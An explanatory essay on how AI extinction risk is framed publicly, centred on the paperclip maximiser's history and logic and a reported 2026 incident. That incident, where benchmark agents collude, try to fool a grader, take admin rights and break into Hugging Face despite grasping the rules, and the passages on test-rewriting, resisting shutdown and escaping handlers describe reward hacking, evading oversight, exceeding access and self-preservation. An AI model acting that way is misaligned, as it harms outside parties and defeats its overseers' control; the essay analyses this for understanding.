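# The Paperclip Maximiser, the Terminator and the Public Framing of AI as an Existential Threat

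## Frames, metaphors and the idea of existential risk

For more than twenty years, the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity has reached the public through a few images, above all the paperclip maximiser and the Terminator. The paperclip maximiser is an imagined machine, far more intelligent than any person, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It destroys humanity as a side effect, because people might switch it off and their bodies contain atoms it could use. In James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*, a military computer network called Skynet builds armed robots to exterminate humanity.

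Some critics say the paperclip maximiser and the Terminator misinform people about what AI is. Others object that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI does now, or that the warnings serve as advertising for the companies that issue them, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Sorting out these complaints requires terms from AI safety and from the study of news and persuasion.

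### What the warnings are about

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, distinguishes existential from catastrophic risks by whether recovery remains possible. A war that killed a billion people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild. The overview's examples of existential outcomes from AI are extinction, a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove, and advanced systems that permanently take power away from humanity.

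A person can worry about existential risk from AI without expecting mass killing. They may instead fear a future in which people live on, perhaps comfortably, with no say in how the world runs. The paperclip maximiser and the Terminator both involve mass killing, and neither gives much idea of this kind of future.

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The definition doesn't require a body, consciousness or feelings. "Nearly all" is a demanding condition, because software can beat people at one task and trail them at another, and a superintelligence would have to be far ahead at both. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own Claude models, gives an example of each from the first half of 2026. Anthropic tests every new model by asking it to make a program that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. In April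 2026 one Claude model made the program about 52 times faster on average, while a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But the company still found Claude well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue.

An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend, which it can do without malice. A coding program told to make some software pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead. In a case this small, a programmer notices and fixes the problem. The usual argument for existential risk combines misalignment with superintelligence. If a machine with the wrong aims is much more capable than the people supervising it, they may be unable to correct it. To conclude that this could lead to extinction, the argument needs further claims about which goals a clever machine could have and what means it would seek to achieve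 them. The paperclip story is meant to illustrate those claims. Some existential risks from AI don't require misalignment. An AI that faithfully obeyed a dictator, for example, could make the dictatorship permanent.

### Entman's four functions

Media researchers call a way of presenting an issue a frame. Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a way that promotes a particular reading of the issue. People use frames to do up to four things: define a problem, name its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy.

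Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. It presented certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems and communist rebels as their cause. The judgement was that the rebels were guilty of atheistic aggression, and the remedy was American support for the other side. A text need not contain all four parts, and many of its sentences will contain none.

A frame's omissions can matter as much as its contents. Entman observed that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news presented two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war likely later. Politicians and journalists argued fiercely over the choice. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait got almost no coverage, so it won few supporters and leaders felt no pressure to consider it.

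The best-known demonstration of a framing effect is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retold. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme had a certain outcome, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the certain outcome as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose that programme, but only 22 percent did when they described the same outcome as 400 people dying.

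### One fact in three frames

According to Anthropic, as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that the company was merging into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

An extinction frame presents AI mainly as something that could kill all humans or permanently take control from them. A writer using it might open by saying that an AI company has handed most of the coding behind its AI to the AI itself, and that nobody is sure of keeping control if this continues. A present-harms frame presents AI mainly through the damage it does now, such as bias, misinformation, job loss and harm to users. A writer using this frame might open by saying that a machine now does the tasks on which junior programmers used to learn their trade. A progress frame presents AI mainly as a source of knowledge, health and wealth. Here the writer might say that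 engineers no longer have to type out code and can finish in weeks what used to take years.

| | Extinction frame | Present-harms frame | Progress frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem** | People may lose control of systems that build their own successors | Beginners lose their way into a skilled trade | Slow, tedious work holds up science and medicine |
| **Cause** | Misalignment that grows from model to model, and rivalry that keeps companies from slowing down | Employers who automate junior work to save money | Too few skilled people with too few hours |
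| **Judgement** | Reckless | Unfair: owners gain and young workers pay | Good, and delay has victims too |
| **Remedy** | A slowdown or pause that outsiders can verify | Job protection, training and duties on employers | Faster development and wider use |

All three writers could report the 80 percent figure correctly, and even work from the same document, and still leave their readers worried about different things. Anthropic wrote that today's rare cases of misalignment might compound as models build their successors, "until we lose control of them". The company also described more than 800 software fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a human four years. The document contains less for the present-harms writer, but one employee regretted that colleagues now ask Claude for the small favours they used to ask of each other, and called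 each one "a lost bid for human collaboration".

These frames appear in news reports. In January, Fortune (2026) presented engineers' remarks about AI-written code as news of a leap in output. One of them, Boris Cherny of Anthropic, had submitted 22 code changes one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude. In June the magazine set the 80 percent figure beside a warning about AI that improves itself without meaningful human involvement. The June report (Fortune, 2026) also described Anthropic as "urging an industrywide pause in AI development", which is stronger than what the company wrote. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause, and expected to join one only if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In Entman's terms, Fortune kept Anthropic's definition of the problem but changed the remedy.

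These frames are older and broader than the argument over Claude. *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues*, by Nisbet and Scheufele, lists the ways people present scientific controversies. The list includes "social progress" and a frame labelled Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster or runaway science, in which people either call for precaution against catastrophe or conclude that it is too late to act. It also includes public accountability, which concerns who owns a technology and who abuses power through it, and which resembles much of the writing on AI's present harms. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found a similar set of frames for AI in particular. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) summarises four of their narratives. One is about existential risk, one is about immediate harms such as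 deepfakes, and an "effective accelerationist" one favours rapid development on the grounds that the benefits outweigh minimal risks. The fourth tries to balance the risks against each other, which shows that people can use more than one frame.

Still, people compete to make their own frames prevail, which sociologists call a framing contest. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) traces several such contests through about 371,000 newspaper articles, nearly 1.4 million Twitter posts and 57 interviews with AI professionals. One of the main contests was over whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. Another was over whether an AI system is a passive tool, a humanlike "digital mind" or something in between. The second contest matters a good deal for the Terminator and the paperclip maximiser because both start from a machine that acts on its own goals,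 and someone who thinks of AI as a tool will find them silly before hearing the argument.

One difficulty with the table above is that the three stories about Claude differ in content as well as wording, whereas only the wording changed in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. One story introduces misalignment, and another the job market. In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) objected to calling such differences framing. They argued that if a message about financial risks and a message about social consequences count as two frames of one issue, "framing" covers most of persuasion and explains little. The objection is a good one for experiments, because if an extinction message worries readers more than a message about jobs, they may be responding to new information rather than to the frame. Entman's looser sense is more useful for describing public argument,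 because people in real disputes about AI rarely hold the content fixed and vary only the words.

### Framing and agenda-setting

Framing concerns how people present an issue, while agenda-setting concerns how much attention it gets. The more prominently the media cover an issue, the more important audiences tend to think it is. Scheufele and Tewksbury distinguish agenda-setting, which affects whether people think about an issue, from framing, which affects how they think about it.

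They also expected the two effects to work through different mental processes. Coverage makes an issue easier to recall, and mere exposure may be enough for that. A frame suggests a connection, for instance that a tax should be judged by its effect on unemployment, and a reader probably has to pay some attention to absorb it. The boundary between the two effects is disputed. Maxwell McCombs, a founder of agenda-setting research, regarded framing as a refined form of agenda-setting, in which the media draw attention to some aspects of an issue over others.

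The distinction between agenda-setting and framing is useful for AI because it separates two complaints about extinction talk. The complaint that such talk distracts from present harms is about agenda-setting. It assumes that attention to one danger reduces the attention available for others, which researchers can test by measuring attention. The complaint that the Terminator gives a false picture of the danger is about framing, and it would stand even if the film were rarely mentioned. A surge of coverage like the one that followed the extinction warnings of September 2026 can put AI risk on the agenda without settling which frame readers adopt.

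### Metaphor, thought experiment, stock image

People apply the word "image" to at least three different things in this debate.

A metaphor describes one thing as another, as when AI is called an assistant, a brain or a genie. It gives the unfamiliar thing features of the familiar one, and it misleads when those features do not apply. An article in The Conversation (2026) argues that most popular talk about AI misleads in this way. It says that images of AI as an assistant, an artificial brain or a humanoid robot have little basis in reality and feed an old myth of technology with a life of its own, which runs from Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*. The article recommends not making AI the subject of a sentence when it is actually a tool, and preferring verbs like "process" and "compute" to "imagine" and "create".

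That advice to use the word "tool" suits a spreadsheet better than it suits programs that, as Anthropic describes them, run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other programs. Whether "tool" is the more accurate word depends on what the system does, so choosing it also means taking a side in the dispute over what AI is. The article has its own frame, in which misleading language is the problem and part of the remedy is to turn from "apocalyptic visions to real and present risks".

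A thought experiment is a way of working out what would follow if, for example, a machine had a certain goal and certain abilities. Nobody has to believe that the situation will ever arise. The thought experiment should be judged by whether its conclusion follows from its assumptions, and whether the real world resembles those assumptions in the respects that matter.

Stock images are pictures from commercial libraries, made for wide and generic use. Better Images of AI's *A Guide for Users and Creators* (2023) warns that such pictures strongly influence how non-experts understand a subject, and that many of those for AI are misleading. An Oxford researcher interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* compared using pictures of robots to running a photograph of a pear above an article about apples, because large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots,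 involve no robots. The researcher did not much blame journalists, who mostly use what the picture libraries have. A stock image contains no argument that anyone could check. If it influences readers, it does so by association with a familiar cultural symbol, which Entman counted among the means of making information salient.

The paperclip maximiser is used as a thought experiment, a metaphor and a symbol. It became known as a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. People use it as a metaphor when they call a company a paperclip maximiser, meaning that the company chases one number and ignores the damage. A heap of paperclips, or a reference to the video game *Universal Paperclips*, can also symbolise AI danger, much as a red-eyed robot does. The example suits these uses because the argument depends on a harmless, trivial goal, and a household object that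 fits this description is easy to remember and draw.

An objection to one use of the paperclip story can miss the others. "No company would build a machine just to make paperclips" is a fair reply to someone who offers the story as a forecast, but it doesn't answer the thought experiment. Whether a corporation resembles the machine matters to the metaphor but has no bearing on AI. The picture means nothing to someone who has never heard the story.

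Three questions remain about the paperclip maximiser and the Terminator. The first is how closely they resemble the danger that worried researchers have in mind. The second is how they affect public debate, including the attention given to other harms and the remedies that politicians consider. The third is how people receive them, which needs separate evidence because, as Entman cautioned, finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. Readers may be unmoved by frequent newspaper references to killer robots. Those who have seen the film may also picture the robot while reading an article that never mentions one.

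## What the paperclip maximiser argues

The paperclip maximiser began as Nick Bostrom's attack on the assumption that a very clever machine would have sensible goals, not as a prediction of a paperclip disaster. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) reported that he thought people pictured superintelligent machines as particularly clever maths nerds. A nerd still has most of the goals that other people have, whereas the paperclip maximiser is far cleverer and has none of them.

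### Where the paperclips came from

The idea of a machine that ruins the world in pursuit of a harmless goal predates the paperclip maximiser. Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested that a program for solving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The remark reached most readers through Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which gives no date for it. Minsky's program would harm people by taking materials they are using, without any hostility towards them.

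The paperclips came from an email list called Extropians, whose members hoped that technology would transform human life. One member was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone. In December 1998 he believed nearly the opposite. Another member had worried that people might build AIs the wrong way and that these AIs might not be moral. Yudkowsky hoped not, because he expected a well-built AI to be "a tight chain of pure logic seeking out the correct answers". He even thought it would be immoral to ensure that AIs were kind to humans.

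Bostrom was on the same list. In March 1999 a member doubted that a superintelligence would care about anything as mundane as its supply of atoms. "Why not?" Bostrom replied. He argued that if the machine were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, we could all be dead, unless somebody had made sure it was ethical.

By 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky had changed his mind, and in a post to the list he described the hostile AIs he feared as "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He used the phrase in passing and did not explain it.

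That summer, at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, Bostrom presented *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which gave the example its familiar form. The paper mentions paperclips twice. The first mention, in a list of ways superintelligence differs from other technologies, is as a "completely arbitrary" goal that a machine might have and would resist any attempt to change. In the second, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing a machine's goals, and the machine turns first Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

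Although the story is a warning, Bostrom concluded at the end of the paper that the safest course was probably to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He thought that someone would build it sooner or later if it was possible at all, and that it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as terrorists with advanced nanotechnology.

It is unclear who thought of paperclips first. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, on the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, used to credit Bostrom's paper with the first description. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, on LessWrong's sister site, the Alignment Forum, now credits Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's post is nearly five months older than Bostrom's talk, but Bostrom must have written the paper some time before presenting it, and the two men read each other's work. Yudkowsky remembers writing an even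 earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

### A wrong instruction or an alien goal

The question of credit would hardly matter if both men had used paperclips to make the same point. Yudkowsky says they did not.

The accident in Bostrom's scenario comes from a mistake in the instructions. The machine pursues the goal its programmers wrote down, which is not what they wanted. AI researchers call this an outer alignment failure. Similarly, a machine told to eliminate cancer could vaporise everyone who might get it, and a machine that measures human happiness by counting smiles could rearrange people's faces into smiles.

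In Yudkowsky's version, nobody asks for paperclips or anything like them. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing a final goal into it. They repeatedly adjust billions of numbers so that its outputs score better, and they keep whatever internal machinery results. That machinery may pursue what the developers were scoring, or something that only correlated with a good score during training. In a roughly similar way, evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sugar and use contraception.

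Yudkowsky imagined a stranger outcome, in which tiny molecular structures that look a bit like paperclips happen to meet the machine's goal using the least material. He later preferred to call them squiggles, because "paperclip" made people think of a factory filling an order. The usual name for this failure is inner misalignment.

His 2003 post does not mention training or explain where the machine got its goal. The evidence that he meant an alien goal comes from what he said years later, whereas Bostrom described the programmers' mistake in print at the time. So the popular reading is hardly a misreading of Bostrom.

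The difference matters because the remedies differ. If the danger is a badly chosen instruction, people can choose a better one or build a machine that works out what they meant. If training can produce a goal that nobody chose, careful wording won't help. Developers would then need a way to check what goals a system has learned, or a training method that reliably gives it the right ones.

### The argument in four premises

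Neither version explains by itself why the machine would destroy humanity. For that the story needs two general claims, which Bostrom (2012) named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will*, and two further assumptions about the machine. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
2. A single unbounded goal: the machine wants one thing, more of it is always better, and nothing else counts.
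3. Instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as resources and survival, because those means help with nearly any goal.
4. Decisive power: the machine becomes able to get those means whatever people do to stop it.

If all four hold, the machine takes everything it can use, including the farmland, the power stations and eventually the people. When the economist Bryan Caplan listed AI among the disasters he thought unlikely, Yudkowsky (2016) asked him which of the argument's steps he denied. He wrote that a paperclip maximiser has nothing against you, but that leaving you alive represents "an opportunity cost and a number of foregone paperclips".

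The orthogonality thesis does not by itself imply that a superintelligence would be dangerous. It allows for one that wants only to serve humanity, an example Bostrom gave just before the paperclip maximiser. But it does mean we cannot assume that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be too wise to do harm.

### Would a million paperclips be enough?

People often propose to fix the story by giving the machine a limit. Some arithmetic shows how much that would help.

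Suppose a machine has made a million paperclips, and it can either stop or try to seize the world's steel. The attempt has a 1 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, the machine will have 10¹² paperclips, a million million. If it fails, people will destroy the machine and melt down its paperclips, leaving none. A machine that values every paperclip equally compares the expected numbers:

- Stopping: 1 × 10⁶ = 10⁶
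- Gambling: (0.01 × 10¹²) + (0.99 × 0) = 10¹⁰

The gamble has 10,000 times the expected value of stopping, even though it fails 99 times in 100. The machine would take it at any chance of success better than one in a million.

This result depends on how the machine values additional paperclips. The table shows the same choice for machines with other goals. For the last machine, success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

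| What the machine values | Stop at 1 million | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every paperclip equally | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 | Gamble |
| The square root of the number | 1,000 | 10,000 | Gamble |
| The logarithm of the number (base 10, after adding one) | About 6 | 0.12 | Stop |
| Having at least 1 million | 1 | 0.01 | Stop |

A machine that values each extra paperclip less than the last may still gamble, as the square root shows. The logarithm flattens fast enough to prevent the gamble in this case. If the goal is "at least 1 million", a trillion paperclips are worth no more than a million, so the machine has no reason to gamble for them.

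The machine may still seek more certainty. It can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly, since a camera may be faulty or some of the paperclips may be defective. If it is 99.9 percent sure, its expected score is 0.999, and a recount that raised its confidence to 99.99 percent would add 0.0009. Because nothing else affects its score, even this tiny gain gives it a reason to use any amount of steel and electricity on the recount, and then on another.

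AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* retells a version in which the machine's goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The machine does so but can never be certain that it has, so it eventually converts the solar system into equipment for counting them more accurately. If the goal were "at least" one million, it could also make spare paperclips.

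But the recounting machine has paperclips to lose. If seizing the power grid for a better count carried a 1 percent chance that people would fight back and melt the paperclips down, the attempt would lower the machine's expected score by about 0.01. Removing all the remaining doubt would raise the score by only 0.001, so the machine would leave the grid alone. A limit on the goal therefore does a good deal to restrain a machine that people can still defeat, but much less if the machine can take what it likes without risk.

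Designers could instead tell the machine to accept any plan that is 99 percent likely to work. It would then have no need to recount, but it would also have no reason to choose a modest plan over a drastic one, because both would pass. To rule out the drastic plans, the designers would have to specify what matters besides paperclips, which was the original difficulty.

### "A machine that clever would not be so stupid"

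In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker called the story incoherent because it requires a machine smart enough to outwit humanity but foolish enough to wreck the world through an elementary misunderstanding. He argued that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals.

The usual reply is that the machine understands what people want but doesn't care, much as a con man understands what his victims want. Yudkowsky (2000), in another mailing-list post, had already defined "stupid" in a technical sense that fits this reply. Reasoning is stupid if it is implausible at the agent's level of intelligence, as when an agent pursues a subgoal that interferes with its own higher goal. By that standard, it isn't stupid for a machine that wants only paperclips to dismantle a city for the steel.

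Yudkowsky (2004) argued that a machine can learn everything it needs for its task while "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". Keith Henson, a contributor to another of Yudkowsky's mailing lists, questioned this the same year. If the machine started thinking about what paperclips are for, he suggested, it might switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers because they do a better job, and finally give up on fastening paper and make magnetic media instead. But this example changes the machine's target. Report covers do a better job only if the goal is to hold paper together, and the maximiser's goal is to make paperclips.

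A deeper form of the objection holds that anyone who truly understood that killing is wrong would be moved not to kill. Philosophers call this link between moral judgement and motivation moral internalism, and Yudkowsky's 2016 statement of orthogonality includes the claim that it is false. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest too full of jargon to judge. Philosophers still argue about internalism, but the paperclip story requires only a machine that can predict what people will call wrong without that prediction changing its goals. Such a machine seems quite possible, whether or not we would say it "truly" understands.

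Pinker's objection seriously weakens the wrong-instruction version of the argument. If a machine can infer what its makers meant, and they have succeeded in giving it the goal of doing that, a badly worded instruction need not end in disaster. The objection is much weaker against the alien-goal version, which involves no misunderstanding.

Showing that a mind is possible also doesn't show that it is likely. Orthogonality is a claim about all the minds that could exist, and engineers will build only a few of them. A superintelligence that wants nothing but paperclips could be possible in principle even if no practical method of building AI would ever produce one. Writers on AI risk have sometimes treated the thought experiment as if it established that such a machine is likely as well as possible.

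Erik Larson's essay *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, October 2026) criticises the thought experiment as a method. It argues that thought experiments like Bostrom's reveal less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears. Larson places the maximiser in a long tradition. Leibniz imagined walking through a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push against other parts. The young Einstein wondered what the world would look like if he could run beside a beam of light.

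Of those two examples, Einstein's gradually led to special relativity, which physicists could test, while Leibniz's still divides philosophers after three centuries. The paperclip maximiser can show without any test that being clever doesn't imply being kind, because a counterexample only has to be coherent. But it is a weak guide to what AI companies will actually produce, and Larson has a point there. Being able to picture a single-minded machine easily is no evidence that training will produce one.

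### Do language models fit the story?

Large language models are poor examples of the literal-minded genie in the popular story, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing what people usually mean by a request. A chatbot told to run a paperclip factory will probably ask how many paperclips you want.

Commenters on JDP's *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on LessWrong, disagreed over whether Bostrom had assumed that AIs would fail to understand what people mean by the goals they set. His 2003 paper, at least, does not assume this. Bostrom suggested enlisting the superintelligence to work out the real intention behind a request, so that clumsy wording would do less harm. He put far more weight on whether the machine would have "philanthropic" values.

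The absence of a single goal is a more serious problem for the argument. Bostrom reasoned that a machine whose top goal is X will not change that goal to Y, because doing so would make X less likely. This is why the paperclip maximiser never abandons its goal. But he restricted the reasoning to machines with a definite, clearly identified top goal. He thought it need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and may have no top goal.

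Language models seem more like humans in this respect. They have no ultimate goal written into their code, and what they pursue varies a great deal with the instructions and the setting. Bostrom had recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit top goal as a safety measure, because it would protect a friendly goal as stubbornly as an unfriendly one. The industry instead built models without such a goal, which gave up that protection but also removed some of the danger.

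Today's systems are not paperclip maximisers, but a system can still do harm if it pursues an ordinary task too hard and treats other people's rules as obstacles.

### From wanting more to taking everything

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, gives an early list of convergent means, including self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change, self-improvement and acquiring resources. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something specifically counteracts it, which need not involve any feeling. Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. Even this simple task gives the robot a reason to stay in working order, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead.

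The reasoning is sound but limited. More steel, money or computing power will rarely make a goal harder to reach, since an agent can leave the surplus unused. But acquiring them takes effort and may provoke resistance, and a machine that needs steel can also buy it. Theft is the better plan only if it is easy and safe enough. Instrumental convergence therefore supplies a reason to take things, but that reason becomes overwhelming only when nobody can resist.

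Designers may also be able to remove some of these reasons. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, showed that a machine can have reason to let people switch it off if it is uncertain what they want and treats their decision as information about that. The paperclip maximiser story gets part of its force from assuming that the machine is certain of its goal.

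The argument therefore depends heavily on the AI having decisive power. In 2003 Bostrom thought the first superintelligence would quite possibly be "unrivalled". It would plan better than anyone, invent weapons that could disarm a nuclear state, and perhaps talk its handlers into releasing it even if it could communicate only by text. He also thought the step from roughly human-level AI to full superintelligence might take days rather than years, which would leave everyone else no time to catch up. The Alignment Forum's entry adds a route that doesn't require such a leap. In a society that AI already largely runs, one system might take over the rest with some fairly narrow trick.

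Pinker doubted that people clever enough to build such a machine would put it in charge of the world without testing it. Others expect many developers to improve AI over years, so that any one system faces rivals of similar strength. If they are right, a misaligned machine could still do serious damage, but it would have to bargain with its rivals or hide from them, or they would defeat it. Of the four premises, decisive power is the one that would let an accident cause human extinction. The paperclip story does least to support this premise, because it assumes the machine has the power and describes what it would do with it.

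### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 came closer to testing these premises. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use one particular flaw to break into a practice program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets.

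Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced the trouble to unsolvable tasks. By one estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the practice programs could not be beaten through the permitted flaw. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

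Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had got the flag improperly, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

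This looks a lot like the machine that keeps recounting its million paperclips. The goal had a limit, because an agent either passes its task or doesn't, but the effort continued because it was unclear whether the work done so far would count.

The agents had not misunderstood their instructions either. The instructions clearly limited them to the intended flaw, and the agents discussed this limit at length while working to get around it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in anyway. They reasoned that it would help the shared research on cheating, and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Wijk and colleagues also quoted an agent that judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out of it. The reply that language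 models grasp what people want is therefore true, but it is much less reassuring than it sounds, because a model can understand a limit and still break it.

The agents' behaviour partly supports instrumental convergence. Without being asked to, they built shared tools to reach the internet more easily and gained administrator rights over the software store they were communicating through. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to trick the grader, but some agents wanted infrastructure or login credentials that the group could share. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that much of this effort was broad and opportunistic, and summed up the attitude as "we should increase our capabilities, our knowledge, our freedom of action".

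Self-preservation is harder to find. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and others recruited agents that had little budget left. This behaviour doesn't refute the theory, because a paperclip maximiser would also sacrifice a copy of itself for more paperclips. But it fits badly with the image of a machine clinging to its own existence, which is much closer to Skynet's motive in *The Terminator*. One also wouldn't expect a machine with a single goal to help strangers with different tasks.

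The agents also had nothing like decisive power. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of them stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. One agent that lost access assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait. OpenAI has said that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July, the last date within the investigators' remit.

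The case does not show whether Bostrom's lesson or Yudkowsky's fits better. OpenAI's instructions were clear, which is evidence against a badly worded order. But training may have rewarded a passing score regardless of how the model got it, which would be a mistake in the goal itself. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which may partly explain the readiness to help.

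The evidence about the agents' motives also calls for caution. The investigators could not question the main model involved, an unreleased research system. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although that model had itself accounted for around 5 percent of the activity. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and selected most of them by searching for agents that had used the message board, so the 90 percent figure does not describe the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

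Even so, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). The incident is the best evidence so far that AI agents will seek resources nobody offered them in order to finish a task. It also shows that they can do so with a limited goal and a clear understanding of the rules, but it provides no evidence that they pursue a single goal without limit.

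### Minsky's machine after the Riemann proof

In Minsky's story, a machine goes after Earth's resources because it judges the available computers inadequate for proving the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers proved the hypothesis with the help of AI in November 2026, using the computers available, so the story is wrong on that detail.

The argument is that a machine whose only goal is to solve a problem has a reason to take more resources if it cannot solve the problem with those it has. The proof doesn't refute this, because an AI system that reaches the solution with the computers it already has never has to decide whether to take more. We also learn little from such a success about what the system would have done if it could have seized other people's machines.

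The Riemann hypothesis is a less extreme example than the paperclips because a machine can finish proving it, unlike making as many paperclips as possible. The result is also easier to verify than a paperclip count. A computer can check a fully formalised proof line by line, so the machine would have little reason to fill a solar system with equipment to rule out mistakes.

Minsky worried about a machine that cannot finish its task with the resources it has. The unsolvable ExploitGym tasks put agents in roughly that position four months before the proof, and hundreds of them looked for help on computers that belonged to someone else.

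## How the paperclip image has been used and misread

Probably few people who know about the paperclip maximiser have read Bostrom's 2003 paper. They are more likely to have come across the idea in a browser game, an essay about capitalism or a news story listing the ways AI might kill everyone. Each of these kept only part of his argument.

### Playing the machine

In October 2017 Frank Lantz, a game designer who directed New York University's Game Center, released *Universal Paperclips*. It is free, runs in a web browser and consists almost entirely of text, numbers and buttons. The player starts by clicking a button to make paperclips one at a time. Sales pay for machines that take over the clicking, and upgrades follow until, as Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* put it, "the game is basically playing itself". Several Business Insider staff quickly became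 addicted.

Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a review of the game, describes how a program inside the game next learns to play the stock market and earns money far faster than the paperclips do. "HypnoDrones", supposedly a form of advertising, then bring the whole world under the machine's control. Self-copying space probes follow, and the player starts turning the universe into paperclips.

The machine's human owners give it more computing power only as they come to trust it. The player can earn that trust with good deeds, such as curing cancer, bringing world peace and reversing male baldness. With enough trust, the player can release the drones, and after that people no longer matter. A friend of Rhizome's reviewer sent late-night texts about the game, including "I can cure cancer soon" and, in another, a plan to release some drones.

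This part of the game answers the "too stupid" objection better than most written replies do. The player knows exactly what people want, because the player gains their trust by supplying it. The player then betrays them without misunderstanding or hating them. The eagerness of human players is not evidence of how an AI would behave, since Lantz succeeded in designing the game to make a rising number feel good.

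Late in the game, as the probes copy themselves, the values of some copies drift, which doesn't happen in Bostrom's story. These "Drifters" go to war with the player. If the player wins and refuses their offer of exile, the game ends with the machine taking apart its probes, its factories and finally its own computers to make the last few paperclips.

The reviewers disagreed about the subject of the game. Business Insider took it as a lesson about why AI could be dangerous. Rhizome called the thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation", and complained that Bostrom criticised the race to build AI but not the economic system behind it. The reviewer noted that players of Lantz's game have to retrain themselves to put paperclips before wealth, and even then are still just making numbers go up. Rhizome also doubted that an AI clever enough to take over would want to eradicate people,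 since it would see us as a resource and would only need to give us something to click.

### The company as paperclip maximiser

Two science fiction writers gave the economic reading its best-known form in December 2017. In an essay for BuzzFeed News, Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's version of the story, in which an AI built to pick strawberries covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that so many technologists took seriously a danger that sounds absurd to most people because they were used to their own companies behaving this way, pursuing growth whatever it does to everyone else. He thought the superintelligence they imagined was really unrestrained capitalism. Charles Stross, speaking at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, called corporations "slow AI", meaning artificial agents made of people and rules, with goals that their members need not share.

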